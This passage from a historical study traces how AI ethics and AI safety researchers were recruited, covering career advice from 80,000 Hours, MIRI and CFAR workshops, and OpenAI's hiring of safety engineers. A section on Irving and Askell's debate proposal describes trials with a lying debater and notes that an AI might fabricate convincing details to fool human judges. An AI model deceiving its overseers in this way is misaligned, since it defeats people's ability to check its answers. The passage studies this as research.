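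An ethics owner could personally object to what the company wanted. It was easier to argue for changes that limited harm than for changes that benefited users. The results of ethics work were hard to measure, and a practice that suited one product might not suit another.

The other two tensions come from the limits of what a company can observe. In Marketplace's *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, Moss gave the example of a ride-share company. It knows how a change affects its passengers, but knows very little about people who rely on public transport in neighbourhoods where ride-share cars are becoming more common.

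Salesforce had a similar problem because its customers were businesses. Baxter told Business Insider that the company could not see their data or models, so it could not know whether they used the software irresponsibly. Salesforce added a warning to its product. If a customer marks race as a sensitive field, the software flags other fields that closely track it, such as ZIP code. The warning has limited effect because the customer can ignore it and keep those fields.

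### How much influence they had

Salesforce credits its ethics staff with other changes to its products. The staff worked with a marketing software team to replace targeting by demographic group with targeting by interests and behaviour. Advertisements for makeup, for instance, would no longer need to exclude men who buy it. In Radical AI's podcast interview *What do you need to know about AI Ethics*, Baxter described a team whose software judged the sentiment of a text. An engineer noticed a harmful bias, and the team removed it, which lowered accuracy by only 2 per cent. The product manager told Baxter he would happily accept that loss.

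These accounts should be read with some caution because they come from the company and from an employee whose job was partly public relations. In the sentiment case, an engineer found the fault, and Baxter said that she had not thought of the solution herself. She may have contributed indirectly by helping to create a climate in which the team wanted to fix the fault. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely discuss the products they decide not to launch, so there may also be successes that outsiders never hear about.

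Baxter was also open about the failure of her first talks to colleagues, in which she showed some of the worst examples of AI. Audiences gasped and praised the talks but did not act on them. When she followed up, teams replied that they made sales or customer service software and had nothing to do with parole decisions or predictive policing. She concluded that each talk had to address the listeners' own product and tell engineers, writers and designers what each should do.

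*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 25 interviews, found that ethics staff at other companies met the same friendly inaction. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers, but four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. All but one had a graduate degree, in subjects that ranged from computer science to the humanities. The researchers sought variety, so this mix doesn't show what a typical ethics worker had studied. They contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most to complain about may be missing. The team did its observation in 2022, after most of the hiring described here. One of the four researchers worked at Google Research.

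Ali and colleagues identified three main obstacles:

- Product managers controlled time and money, and they resisted anything that might delay a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained their model, when changes were expensive.
- Companies rewarded staff for results such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness had no comparable number. Some engineers responded to a fairness test by asking whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 per cent, a question that often had no clear answer.
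- Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. One doctoral student had three bosses during a three-month internship.

Ethics workers got around these obstacles mainly through tact and personal contacts. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead learned their jargon and offered to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Someone promoted from within, like Baxter, would already have many of these contacts, while a scholar hired from outside would have to build them, and either could lose them in a reorganisation.

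Ethics staff had more influence at some companies. A small minority of the interviewees described compulsory assessments at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve any use the company considered sensitive. Others said that product teams took their advice when the teams had asked for it early.

Elsewhere, employees might not know that their company had an ethics team. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is weak evidence, since the sample was small and drawn from acquaintances, but product managers' decisions were the ones ethics staff most needed to affect.

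For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry or had done so in the previous three years. These workers could win changes to a product by presenting them as preparation for regulation or as quality control, but such arguments were not enough for other concerns. This suggests that a request to fix a program that worked badly for some customers had a fair chance of success, much better than that of an objection to building the program at all.

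Those who did make such objections had little protection. One man, who had started the ethics work at his company, told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower there without any protection. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and pointed to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

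## Career advice and training programmes that led to safety jobs

Kathy Baxter had to write the description of her own ethics job at Salesforce, but people who wanted to work on AI safety could follow published advice on how to do so. Much of it came from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. Its founders started it in 2011 while deciding on their own careers, and it gave free advice, mainly to graduates in their twenties. In its annual review, 80,000 Hours (2016) reported costs of £250,000 for the year and 834,000 visitors to its website between January and November.

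In 2015 the charity's staff decided that the effective-altruist community's shortage of technical safety researchers was one of its most pressing, and they began looking for people to fill the gap.

### From an argument to an introduction

80,000 Hours' advice started with the choice of a problem. The charity's staff ranked a problem highly if it mattered a great deal, few people worked on it and extra effort was likely to help. In 2016 they published scores for different problems. *Machine Learning PhDs*, the charity's career review from June 2017, listed the development of AI as the problem with the highest score.

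This way of thinking changed the plans of Frances Ding, a Harvard student of biology and computer science who had intended to go to medical school. She came to doubt how much difference she would make as one of many almost identically trained doctors. She had first met effective altruists at a campus event in 2014, then read the charity's articles on AI and received coaching at a conference in Boston in April 2016. By December she had a place on a machine learning course at Cambridge. One of her reasons for the change was that she thought the people developing AI were not diverse enough, a concern usually associated with ethics teams.

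80,000 Hours had published its first guide to this work, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks*, in December 2015. Its staff interviewed academics, managers at AI companies and the head of MIRI, a research group in Berkeley, for the guide. They referred readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and similar sources instead of assessing the danger themselves. They reported that some organisations had more trouble finding researchers than raising money. They also warned that most academics did not yet respect the field, although people who left it could find good jobs in the technology industry. They wrote that economists, philosophers and historians could contribute, but that technical work required someone who could do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or mathematics.

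In *AI safety syllabus* (2016), Jan Leike, later a research scientist at DeepMind, recommended a degree in mathematics and computer science, hard courses over easy ones, and a thesis supervisor with time to spare over a famous one. He advised students to finish a master's degree with at least one conference paper. He wrote that a PhD was "usually a prerequisite" for a research job, and that doctoral students should master their own area before turning to safety, perhaps in their last year or two.

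The syllabus also had a long reading list covering machine learning, statistics, game theory and some philosophy, but no sociology or law. Most of the books were standard university textbooks. Leike told students to attend the major machine learning conferences even without a paper of their own, because they could meet supervisors and collaborators there. One was NIPS, where Timnit Gebru had counted the other Black attendees in 2016. A student who followed the syllabus would therefore get much the same training as any other machine learning researcher, plus a few safety papers.

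For its more practical 2017 review of PhDs, 80,000 Hours spoke to DeepMind scientists and current doctoral students, who said admission depended almost entirely on proof of research ability. Applicants needed strong references and ideally one or two publications, which mattered much more than grades. The degree took four to six years on low pay and could be hard on a student's mental health, but it also gave access to well-paid jobs. The median machine learning engineer earned $150,000 a year, and a graduate who didn't find safety work could donate part of such a salary.

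Interviews on the charity's podcast let listeners hear from people who already had safety jobs. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), from March 2018, covered Leike's research and DeepMind's application process. Listeners who wanted technical career advice also learned how to get into the effective altruism movement. Before the interview, the host, Robert Wiblin, advertised the movement's main conference, Effective Altruism Global. He explained that the organisers were more likely to admit people who already knew the movement's key ideas, and suggested that newcomers start with a smaller regional event.

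Readers could then apply for personal coaching, which replaced the charity's workshops in 2017. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) describes the process. The charity's web page on AI ended with an offer of help for anyone who wanted to work in safety. The coaches chose the applicants they thought they could help most and who had the best chance of entering a career the charity recommended. Those chosen wrote out their plans and questions, then spoke to a coach on Skype for 30 to 60 minutes. The coach helped them narrow down their options and suggested further reading, then offered introductions to researchers and told them about specific jobs and sources of funding. Some applicants met David Krueger, a doctoral student in Montreal who had contributed to Leike's syllabus and now acted as a mentor.

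In September 2017 the website had about 163,000 visitors, of whom 225 applied for coaching and 41 received it. The staff expected eight of those 41 to make a major career change within 18 months, in AI or another field. Of the 274 most promising applicants that year, 132 came through appeals on the website and 62 through Effective Altruism Global conferences.

Zac Kenton went through most of these steps. In 2016 he was a PhD student at Queen Mary University of London, planning an academic career in theoretical physics. According to an appendix to 80,000 Hours' 2018 review, he discovered effective altruism through the charity's career guide and decided to switch to AI safety. He took a job as a data scientist at ASI, a company run by members of the movement. He also had an advising session with 80,000 Hours, whose advisers introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish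 in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in AI safety at Oxford.

Some people needed money to retrain. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), of which 80,000 Hours was legally a part, had a grants programme that could pay their living costs. *CEA's 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017) reports grants to 21 projects in the programme's first year. These projects came from across the effective altruism movement, so probably few people used a grant to prepare for a safety job.

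### A route for engineers

In November 2018 the podcast presented a much faster route into safety jobs. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed Catherine Olsson, a research software engineer at Google Brain who had left a doctoral programme with a master's degree, and Daniel Ziegler, who had left a PhD at Stanford and joined OpenAI's safety team after six weeks of preparation. Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to go with the episode, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (80,000 Hours, 2018).

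The guide was for people with a technical degree who could pass a Google software engineering interview and were willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Some safety teams would hire such people without any experience of machine learning. For the other engineering posts, Olsson expected at least 200 hours of focused practice. She recommended the following steps:

1. Take an introductory online course, perhaps while still in an ordinary software job.
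2. Choose a branch of machine learning that interests a particular laboratory, and ask the manager of its team for comments on a study plan.
3. Read a few dozen of the main papers and rebuild some of the algorithms in them until they work.
4. Apply, with that work as evidence of skill.

Olsson told readers that they did not need to invent anything new or, at this stage, even study safety, and that it was probably better to practise on well-known algorithms.

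The change happened because some safety questions could now be studied through experiments with real programs, and teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere were advertising for people to build those programs. The charity responded to this demand by learning which skills the laboratories lacked and telling its readers.

80,000 Hours still recommended PhDs, though its staff had written as early as 2015 that people could sometimes skip the degree. Leike was still describing the doctoral route in March 2018. The charity had come to give separate advice for the laboratories' two main technical posts, research scientist and research engineer. In *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019), Carey, who sometimes coached for the charity, said that someone with a couple of years as a Google engineer and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at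 a top laboratory. The engineering route opened safety work to more kinds of people, but in 2018 the charity had also raised the standard at which it recommended technical AI research, and it recorded fewer moves into the field as a result.

*AI safety technical research*, a more recent guide from 80,000 Hours, still makes this division. It says that strong software engineers can apply right away, while a PhD from a leading department prepares people to direct research.

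### Workshops, internships and fellowships

The rationalist community had its own training organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught techniques for clearer reasoning. In 2018 CFAR and MIRI began to run workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI advertised four days at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, California, with sessions on reasoning, forecasts and possible research paths. There were about nine workshops a year with around 15 participants each, so roughly 250 people may have attended by the end of 2019.

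In a progress report, CFAR (2019) described the workshops as a way to find and train programmers for technical alignment research. MIRI had hired six participants by then. CFAR counted 12 participants who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and believed that the workshops had played a real part in nine of these cases. Some participants went to OpenAI's alignment team, the research organisation Ought or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Three of the 12 had already left their positions, two of which were internships.

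The AIRCS workshop provided training and contacts but also served as a long job interview, and one participant, Arthur, found this mixture hard to deal with. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, he wrote that a recruiter turned him down half a week after the event and confirmed that the workshop was the deciding factor. The recruiter had guessed beforehand that Arthur did not know enough about AI safety to join MIRI immediately, and the four days seemed to prove this right.

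MIRI and CFAR staff also ran a summer fellowship at the same house. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019), fellows got free food and lodging but had to stay on site and avoid other major commitments. Together the two programmes made up about half of CFAR's workshop output in 2018 and 2019.

CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, FHI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a CFAR workshop of some kind, and CFAR thought that workshops had helped cause at least 15 of the careers. This is substantial evidence of a link between the rationalist community and safety research. But the total combines two company teams with three research groups, including MIRI, which co-ran some of the workshops, so the share at DeepMind or OpenAI alone could be much lower. Some researchers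 may also have attended after getting their jobs, and those who attended were not necessarily rationalists.

CHAI, the research centre at Berkeley, offered internships. Its interns and MIRI's had a weekend workshop in August 2018, and a notice from CHAI (2018) lists five participants from CHAI, seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation. The list may not include every intern that summer, but it shows that newcomers at a university and an independent institute were meeting early in their careers. CHAI also took on machine learning engineers as visiting scholars for one or two years, and Olsson's guide listed these posts beside the jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind.

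Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, introduced an annual AI fellowship for PhD students in 2018, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. It had also provided half of the money that 80,000 Hours raised for its expansion in 2017, so it was supporting both the advice to do a PhD and some of the students doing one.

Companies also ran training programmes that had no tie to either movement. Google's AI residency gave people with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics a year of deep learning research. Leike recommended it in his syllabus but warned that a place was harder to get than one at a top graduate school. Olsson's guide mentioned similar schemes at OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft. These programmes let people prepare for safety research entirely within the technology industry.

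### How many people the advice moved

By the end of 2016, the charity 80,000 Hours had identified 46 people who had changed their plans because of it and wanted to do AI safety research. All of them had a relevant technical background and worried about risks to humanity's existence. One had taken a job at a leading company trying to build AGI, and another had joined a research centre at Cambridge. A year later, the charity counted more than 15 people who were at graduate school and aiming for technical safety research because of its help. One had published a safety paper and three were writing their own.

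These numbers are modest, though safety teams were small too. The charity's influence on company hiring is hard to see before 2020 because a student who started a PhD in 2017 on its advice would probably still have been at university when Gebru left Google.

According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of those who turned to technical safety were in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject and knew of effective altruism without being active in it. The charity mostly coached people who already had some involvement in the movement, but it also brought in new members. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, 94 respondents, or 7.2 per cent, had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours (2019) reported from a later survey that the figure was 25 per cent among people who first got involved in 2018.

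The charity measured its success mainly by "significant plan changes". It recorded one when a person said they had switched career plans because of the charity and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated each change based on how much good they thought it would do and how likely it was to have happened anyway. The possible ratings were at first 0.1, 1 or 10, and later went up to 1,000. In 2018 the charity advised 217 people and recorded 38 changes rated 10 and another ten rated 100, across all fields.

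A change could receive a high rating without leading to a job. Someone who started graduate school aiming to work on AI safety could count as a 10, because staff thought such a person had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching a position worth 100. About 30 per cent of the changes rated 10 in 2017 came from people who had not yet passed any major milestone, such as getting an offer from a graduate programme.

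It was also difficult to divide credit between organisations, as 80,000 Hours showed with an invented case. Suppose that a woman's career change is worth 50 units of good. One group spends 49 hours helping her, another spends one hour, and she would not have changed careers without both. If each group asks what would have happened without its help, each can claim all 50 units, for a total of 100. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither can claim anything. This matters for safety careers because the same person might read the 80,000 Hours website, attend a CFAR workshop and intern at CHAI.

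The charity also had a financial reason to find successes. In the November 2018 podcast, Wiblin asked listeners to report how the charity had helped them, and explained that donors needed this information to keep funding it. People the advice had helped were probably more willing to answer than people who had read it and done nothing.

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), checked the claims by contacting some of the people behind the most valuable career changes in the 2018 review. When she asked in more detail what they would have done without the charity, some gave it a much smaller role. She estimated that the review had overstated the charity's effect on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours staff admitted that they had been "overly credulous" about how easily they could redirect a career, especially for people who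 already had ties to effective altruism, because the movement often helped people change careers without the charity. Five of the changes they had rated at 100 or more failed their new standard.

Cotra's correction covers all fields together, so it does not give a separate figure for AI safety. But safety recruits had often already had the kind of contact with the movement that made the charity's effect easiest to exaggerate.

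Readers apparently also took 80,000 Hours' emphasis on AI between 2017 and 2019 as a stronger instruction than its staff intended. An informal poll in early 2020 asked active effective altruists how highly the staff valued AI careers relative to other work on humanity's long-term future, and their estimates were two to five times too high. The staff later moved towards that view, and 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would concentrate on AGI.

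### A shared way of judging evidence

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues argued in 2024 that careers advice and forums helped hold the AI safety community together as well as fill vacancies. They call the people around AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with clearly defined values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They count careers advice and forums as part of online community-building, one of four activities that they say sustain the group, along with AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models and continues to read safety papers on the same forums. Such a person could learn which dangers to take seriously, and how to judge arguments about them, from people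 who had learned this in the same places.

CFAR's description of its work supports this argument. CFAR wrote that its curriculum aimed to spread a particular set of "epistemic norms", or standards of reasoning, among a particular set of people. About half of the material at its workshops with MIRI was on rationality. It counted the spread of the word "crux", meaning a point on which a disagreement depends, among its effects on the surrounding culture. Evidence from 80,000 Hours also supports the argument, since almost all of the most valuable career changes it recorded involved meeting its staff or other members of the community.

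The argument is weaker when applied to everyone who worked on safety. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris in an interview that AI safety "is not one thing". MIRI's researchers were proving theorems about decision-making, while her group at Google Brain studied image classifiers that make mistakes when someone slightly alters a picture. These groups needed skills that had little in common. Engineers who followed her guide spent most of their preparation on ordinary machine learning, where they tested an idea by seeing whether the program worked. Leike complained to Wiblin and Harris that people who cared about the far future tended to be very alarmist.

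Ahmed and her colleagues did not examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their work cannot show whether safety researchers agreed on their standards more than fairness researchers did. They also wrote after the movement had received much more money and attention in 2022, and the community they describe may have been more close-knit than the one that supplied recruits in 2017.

The organisers thought a shared education was useful. CFAR said that technical training in alignment was still rare, that its programmes helped people reason better about the problem, and that MIRI got to know candidates before hiring them. For someone outside the field, the practical help may have mattered more. Before she received coaching, Ding already believed that AI might not serve human interests, but she did not see what she could do about it. The coaching, and encouragement from her professors and friends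 at Harvard, persuaded her that a biology student could work on the problem.

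## Safety researchers at OpenAI and Google Brain

Dario Amodei gave the fullest description of what OpenAI looked for when hiring safety researchers. He had moved there from Google Brain in mid-2016 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. By July 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, and a third member was about to start.

### The technical standard

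In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said that a safety researcher needed an extremely strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. OpenAI did not lower the technical bar for people who wanted to work on safety. Their interest also had to go beyond wanting self-driving cars not to crash. Amodei looked for people with a broad view of where AI was heading, though that view could differ completely from his own and did not have to involve AGI.

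He thought that plenty of people in AI already had the interest, and that very strong technical talent was what limited hiring.

Amodei set a high bar partly because, in his experience, people who understood machine learning well also grasped safety problems better once they thought about them. He was nervous even about mathematicians and philosophers who worked on safety without this background. He thought that if they believed machine learning systems could not be made safe, they should know enough to explain why and what the alternative was. He was also suspicious of research that could not be tested experimentally, because he thought people easily fooled themselves.

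The standard probably helped the team inside OpenAI too, because colleagues who doubted the purpose of a safety paper could still judge it as machine learning. Most of Amodei's colleagues thought safety was worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. Daniel Ziegler, who joined the team in 2018, told Wiblin and Harris that the rest of the company respected it, and that it probably helped to be doing "legitimate-seeming ML research".

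OpenAI hired many of its staff from PhD programmes, partly because it knew the professors. Amodei named Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal as good places to study. He was keen to interview doctoral students who had first-authored impressive papers. Some staff had left a PhD after a year or two, interned at OpenAI or DeepMind, and got a job that way. Some of Google's AI residents applied to OpenAI, and interns from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, spent time there. A student at a less well-known university could meet the technical standard but lack these contacts.

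Applicants could practise for OpenAI's test at home. Amodei advised them to pick a model from a recent paper, write the code for it and try to get it working quickly. Anyone who hated this would probably hate the research too. He thought a 17-year-old could start with a graphics processor that cost about $1,000, and had considered buying them for teenagers who could not afford them.

### Exceptions to the PhD route

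Neither Amodei nor Christiano, the two members of OpenAI's safety team in July 2017, had the machine learning PhD that Amodei recommended to young students. Amodei's PhD was in physics, on the workings of the brain, and he did no machine learning until he was 28 or 29. Christiano's was in theoretical computer science. OpenAI had other staff from neuroscience, mathematics and physics. Amodei said that people could easily convert skills from related fields, but he saw no reason for a student who already wanted to do machine learning to take a PhD in something else.

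Chris Olah was a more extreme exception. According to Amodei, he skipped college and went straight to Google, where he had to do a lot to prove himself. Amodei said the technical bar was higher for people without a degree. At Google Brain, Olah worked on ways to see what happens inside a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many simple connected units. One result was Deep Dream, which generates images that strongly activate chosen parts of a network.

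By November 2018 Olah had announced that he was moving to OpenAI. He, Amodei, Christiano and John Schulman, who was already at OpenAI, had all worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so four of the paper's six authors ended up at the same laboratory. Geoffrey Irving, whom Amodei described in 2017 as a friend, had also joined the safety team by then. This suggests that the team's founders already knew many of the people who could meet their standard. It doesn't show that friendship got anyone a job, since these were accomplished researchers in a very small field.

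### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler came to AI safety through effective altruism. He studied computer science at MIT, where he researched formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program works correctly. He helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a PhD in machine learning, although his research had little to do with it.

He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and no research idea of his own that he thought would make a real difference to safety. An analysis of his genetic data had also wrongly suggested that he had a rare heart condition, which added to the stress and made him reconsider his plans. He took a couple of months off, helped a little with a project at CHAI, and decided to look for a research engineering job because he had always liked building software.

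Ziegler applied to OpenAI and to MIRI. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks. Josh Achiam, a researcher on the safety team, had compiled the list. For six weeks Ziegler and a housemate read one or two of the papers a day and rebuilt a handful of the algorithms. Some weeks they worked 12 hours a day.

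They spent much of that time finding out why their programs did not work. They took a week to trace one fault to a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. Another of their programs scored far below OpenAI's own version, and they eventually found that small differences in how the two versions prepared images from a video game mattered more than the errors in their code. Research papers often leave out such details.

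Ziegler got through the interviews without a good understanding of some of the basics, and both organisations offered him a job. He chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach, and in May 2018 he became the team's first research engineer.

Ziegler wanted the job because of effective altruism. He thought he got it mainly because he did well in the interview, where he had to write working machine learning code quickly. His contact with Amodei also helped, because through it he learned exactly what to study. Later applicants could find the same study list through the podcast.

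At OpenAI, Ziegler built and tested programs based on Christiano's and Irving's ideas, which gave the two researchers more time to think. He estimated that perhaps 75 per cent of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. He believed that if OpenAI had not hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least six months.

The team had about six members when Ziegler gave the interview, and it had just opened a post for a general software engineer, with no machine learning experience required. The work included building a website to collect training data from people. The high bar Amodei had described in 2017 therefore no longer applied to every job on the team, though research engineering candidates still had to write machine learning code in the job interview.

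A couple of good programmers did trials with the safety team but did not want to stay because they found machine learning too frustrating. One of them went to work for MIRI.

### Catherine Olsson's move to Google Brain

Catherine Olsson became seriously interested in safety only after OpenAI hired her. She studied computer science and brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, then spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She found the work solitary and slow. She wanted to return to software engineering and expected to end up doing data science at a company she did not care about.

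In the spring of 2016 she contacted Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI who had also gone to MIT and whom she knew slightly. OpenAI was looking for software engineers and, as a trial, asked her to build an interface for one of its tools in her afternoons and evenings. The trial went well, and she moved to San Francisco without a definite job.

Olsson was open about being drawn to deep learning because it was on the rise and offered prestige and high pay. Some of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, so she also wanted to work somewhere that people discussed them. At OpenAI she was surprised by how few people anywhere were thinking very seriously about the long term, and this encouraged her to move her career in that direction.

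Olsson's first job was on Universe, a project to let AI programs train on almost any computer game. It did not catch on with researchers, partly because the games could not run faster than real time. She then worked on a program that played Dota 2, a strategy game for two teams of five. The program learned by playing against itself, so its results were always even and did not show whether it was improving. Olsson helped build a system that measured improvement by having earlier and later versions play each other.

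She next joined Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain, again without all the skills the job needed. She knew little TensorFlow and learned it after she arrived. Olsson did not think anyone was likely to attack a real system with the slightly altered pictures the team studied. She saw them as a simple test case for the larger problem of programs not learning the concepts people hope they will.

Olsson said not much AI safety work was happening at Google Brain, if the term covered only work that the researchers themselves called "AI safety." But she thought several groups there were doing relevant research, including those studying fairness and how to understand neural networks. In her view, a system that treated people unfairly was already out of line with human values. She advised job seekers not to restrict themselves to teams with "safety" in their names, because they would miss important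 problems and good mentors.

Both engineers thought luck had played a part. Olsson happened to leave her PhD when OpenAI was hiring people with her skills, and Ziegler could afford to spend months without a job. Wiblin and Harris had also invited them because they had entered the field without finishing a PhD, so their careers show that this was possible but not how often it worked. Ziegler doubted that many people had tried to prepare in six weeks.

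### How two filters change a team

Ziegler was already committed to safety and had to learn the technical skills, while many machine learning graduates had those skills but would have needed a reason to choose safety. An invented example shows how filtering for interest and ability can change the make-up of a team.

Suppose 1,000 people have just graduated in machine learning. All of them can pass a laboratory's technical test, but only 30 (3 per cent) want to work on safety. Another 400 people, none of them among the graduates, are already committed to safety, perhaps through effective altruism or an online forum. All of them want the job, but only 20 (5 per cent) can pass the test.

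The committed group makes up 400 of the 1,400 people in the pool (29 per cent), but 20 of the 50 who are eligible (40 per cent). If the laboratory picks at random from those 50, about two in five of its recruits will come from the committed group, even though the laboratory gave everyone the same test and never asked about movements or forums.

The committed group's share grows when its pass rate is higher than the rate of interest among graduates, and shrinks when it is lower. The following table changes one number at a time. All the figures are invented.

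| Case | Eligible graduates | Eligible committed people | Committed share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Training raises the committed group's pass rate to 10% | 30 | 40 | 57% |
| A harder test cuts the committed group's pass rate to 2.5% | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Interest among graduates rises to 10% | 100 | 20 | 17% |

The second case resembles what 80,000 Hours hoped to achieve with its careers advice, including Olsson's guide for engineers. The last case may be closer to Amodei's description of a field where many people cared about safety. OpenAI has not published figures on its applicants, so the real rates are unknown.

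The example also leaves out the contacts that Amodei mentioned. A laboratory that hears mainly from students whose professors it knows will recruit more machine learning graduates, while one that advertises to effective altruists will recruit more of the committed group. OpenAI recruited through both channels. Amodei ended his 2017 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast by inviting listeners to apply, and Wiblin then offered coaching to those who wanted such jobs.

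### A call for social scientists

In February 2019, two OpenAI researchers argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) that machine learning alone was not enough for AI safety. They discussed a training method in which people compare two things a program has done and pick the better one, and the program learns from many such choices. This becomes difficult when a person knows too little to judge the answer or has a bias that affects the choice.

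One possible solution was a method called debate, in which two AI programs argue for different answers to a question and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, one program recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and wins. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand, because each program has a reason to point out what the other left out.

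The method could also go badly wrong if judges favored arguments that confirmed their prejudices, because the programs would learn to make more of them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve the decisions of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of weaker judges, but they did not know which group most people would fall into. This was a question about human reasoning, so more machine learning could not settle it.

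Language programs in 2019 were too weak for serious debates, so Irving and Askell proposed that people debate in their place. They had already tried this informally. In one game, two debaters, but not the judge, saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. One debater told the truth about the animal and the other lied. They could draw rectangles to mark where they claimed to see, say, an ear, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won.

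Irving and Askell did not trust this result. A judge could ask both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for a human liar than for someone describing a real picture. An AI program might invent details that quickly without difficulty, so a test with people could make debate look safer than it was.

They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with judges who did not know the subject. In the first, even the person who had watched the debate live believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest debater never noticed. In the second, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and all the judges identified the honest debater. The two debates were about different questions, so the new format may not have been the reason. A proper experiment would have to separate these effects, and the team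 lacked skill in designing such experiments.

Irving and Askell wanted people with experience in human cognition, behaviour and ethics who could design rigorous experiments. The experiments would not require a background in machine learning. They listed experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, with neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. They did not list sociology or anthropology, from which Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru had lobbied to hire at Google. Safety researchers wanted social scientists too, but mainly those who could test how well people judge arguments.

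Amanda Askell had trained in philosophy, not machine learning. She had a degree from Oxford and a PhD from New York University on infinite ethics, which deals with moral questions about infinite amounts of good or harm. OpenAI employed her as a research scientist in ethics and policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*. Someone who knew only her degrees and job title would probably have guessed that she worked on an ethics team.

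OpenAI looked for candidates in universities and the effective altruism movement. In a talk at the movement's 2018 conference in London, Askell invited experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists to email her. She said that philosophy was less useful for running experiments than the audience might think. In its announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said that it was hiring social scientists to do this work full-time. Several OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, and they continued to meet the academics involved.

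The paper suggested that training an advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people to judge debates and answer questions, and many social scientists to get reliable information from them.

Few jobs seem to have followed. In *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI*, a computational cognitive scientist who had spent several years looking for a way into the field guessed that there were between zero and two such openings a year. OpenAI and the research organisation Ought were both hiring when the paper came out. Irving then moved to DeepMind, which later advertised a single post for someone to help with experiments on people. These are one person's impressions, and they do not show how many social scientists OpenAI hired after its announcement.

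The cognitive scientist also thought that readers had taken the paper's title too broadly. The openings were for researchers with roughly PhD-level training who had run many experiments on people, could program and knew some machine learning. An economist with a master's degree and no programming experience would not get one of these jobs. The paper partly supports the broader reading, since it invited anyone with a solid background in experimental social science to take part, but running an experiment is different from getting a permanent post in a laboratory where most colleagues write code.

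An applicant for the DeepMind post had a similar experience. The early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research on people. If this account is typical, psychologists had to pass much the same technical test as everyone else before DeepMind considered the expertise it had advertised for.

Some qualified people also ruled themselves out. The cognitive scientist fitted the role almost exactly, having run an experiment with thousands of participants and worked with computer scientists at CHAI. But the scientist had chosen psychology to understand how people work, so experiments in which people stood in for AI programs did not sound enjoyable, and recruiting others to the field was more appealing.

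## DeepMind's safety team and ethics team compared

DeepMind offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it hired for both kinds of team within a few years, in the same city and under the same founders. If ethics staff at Google and safety staff at OpenAI have different backgrounds, the reason could be that the two companies recruit differently for every job. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to differences between DeepMind's two teams. The comparison is still rough, because the teams did different work and only a few of their members have well-documented careers.

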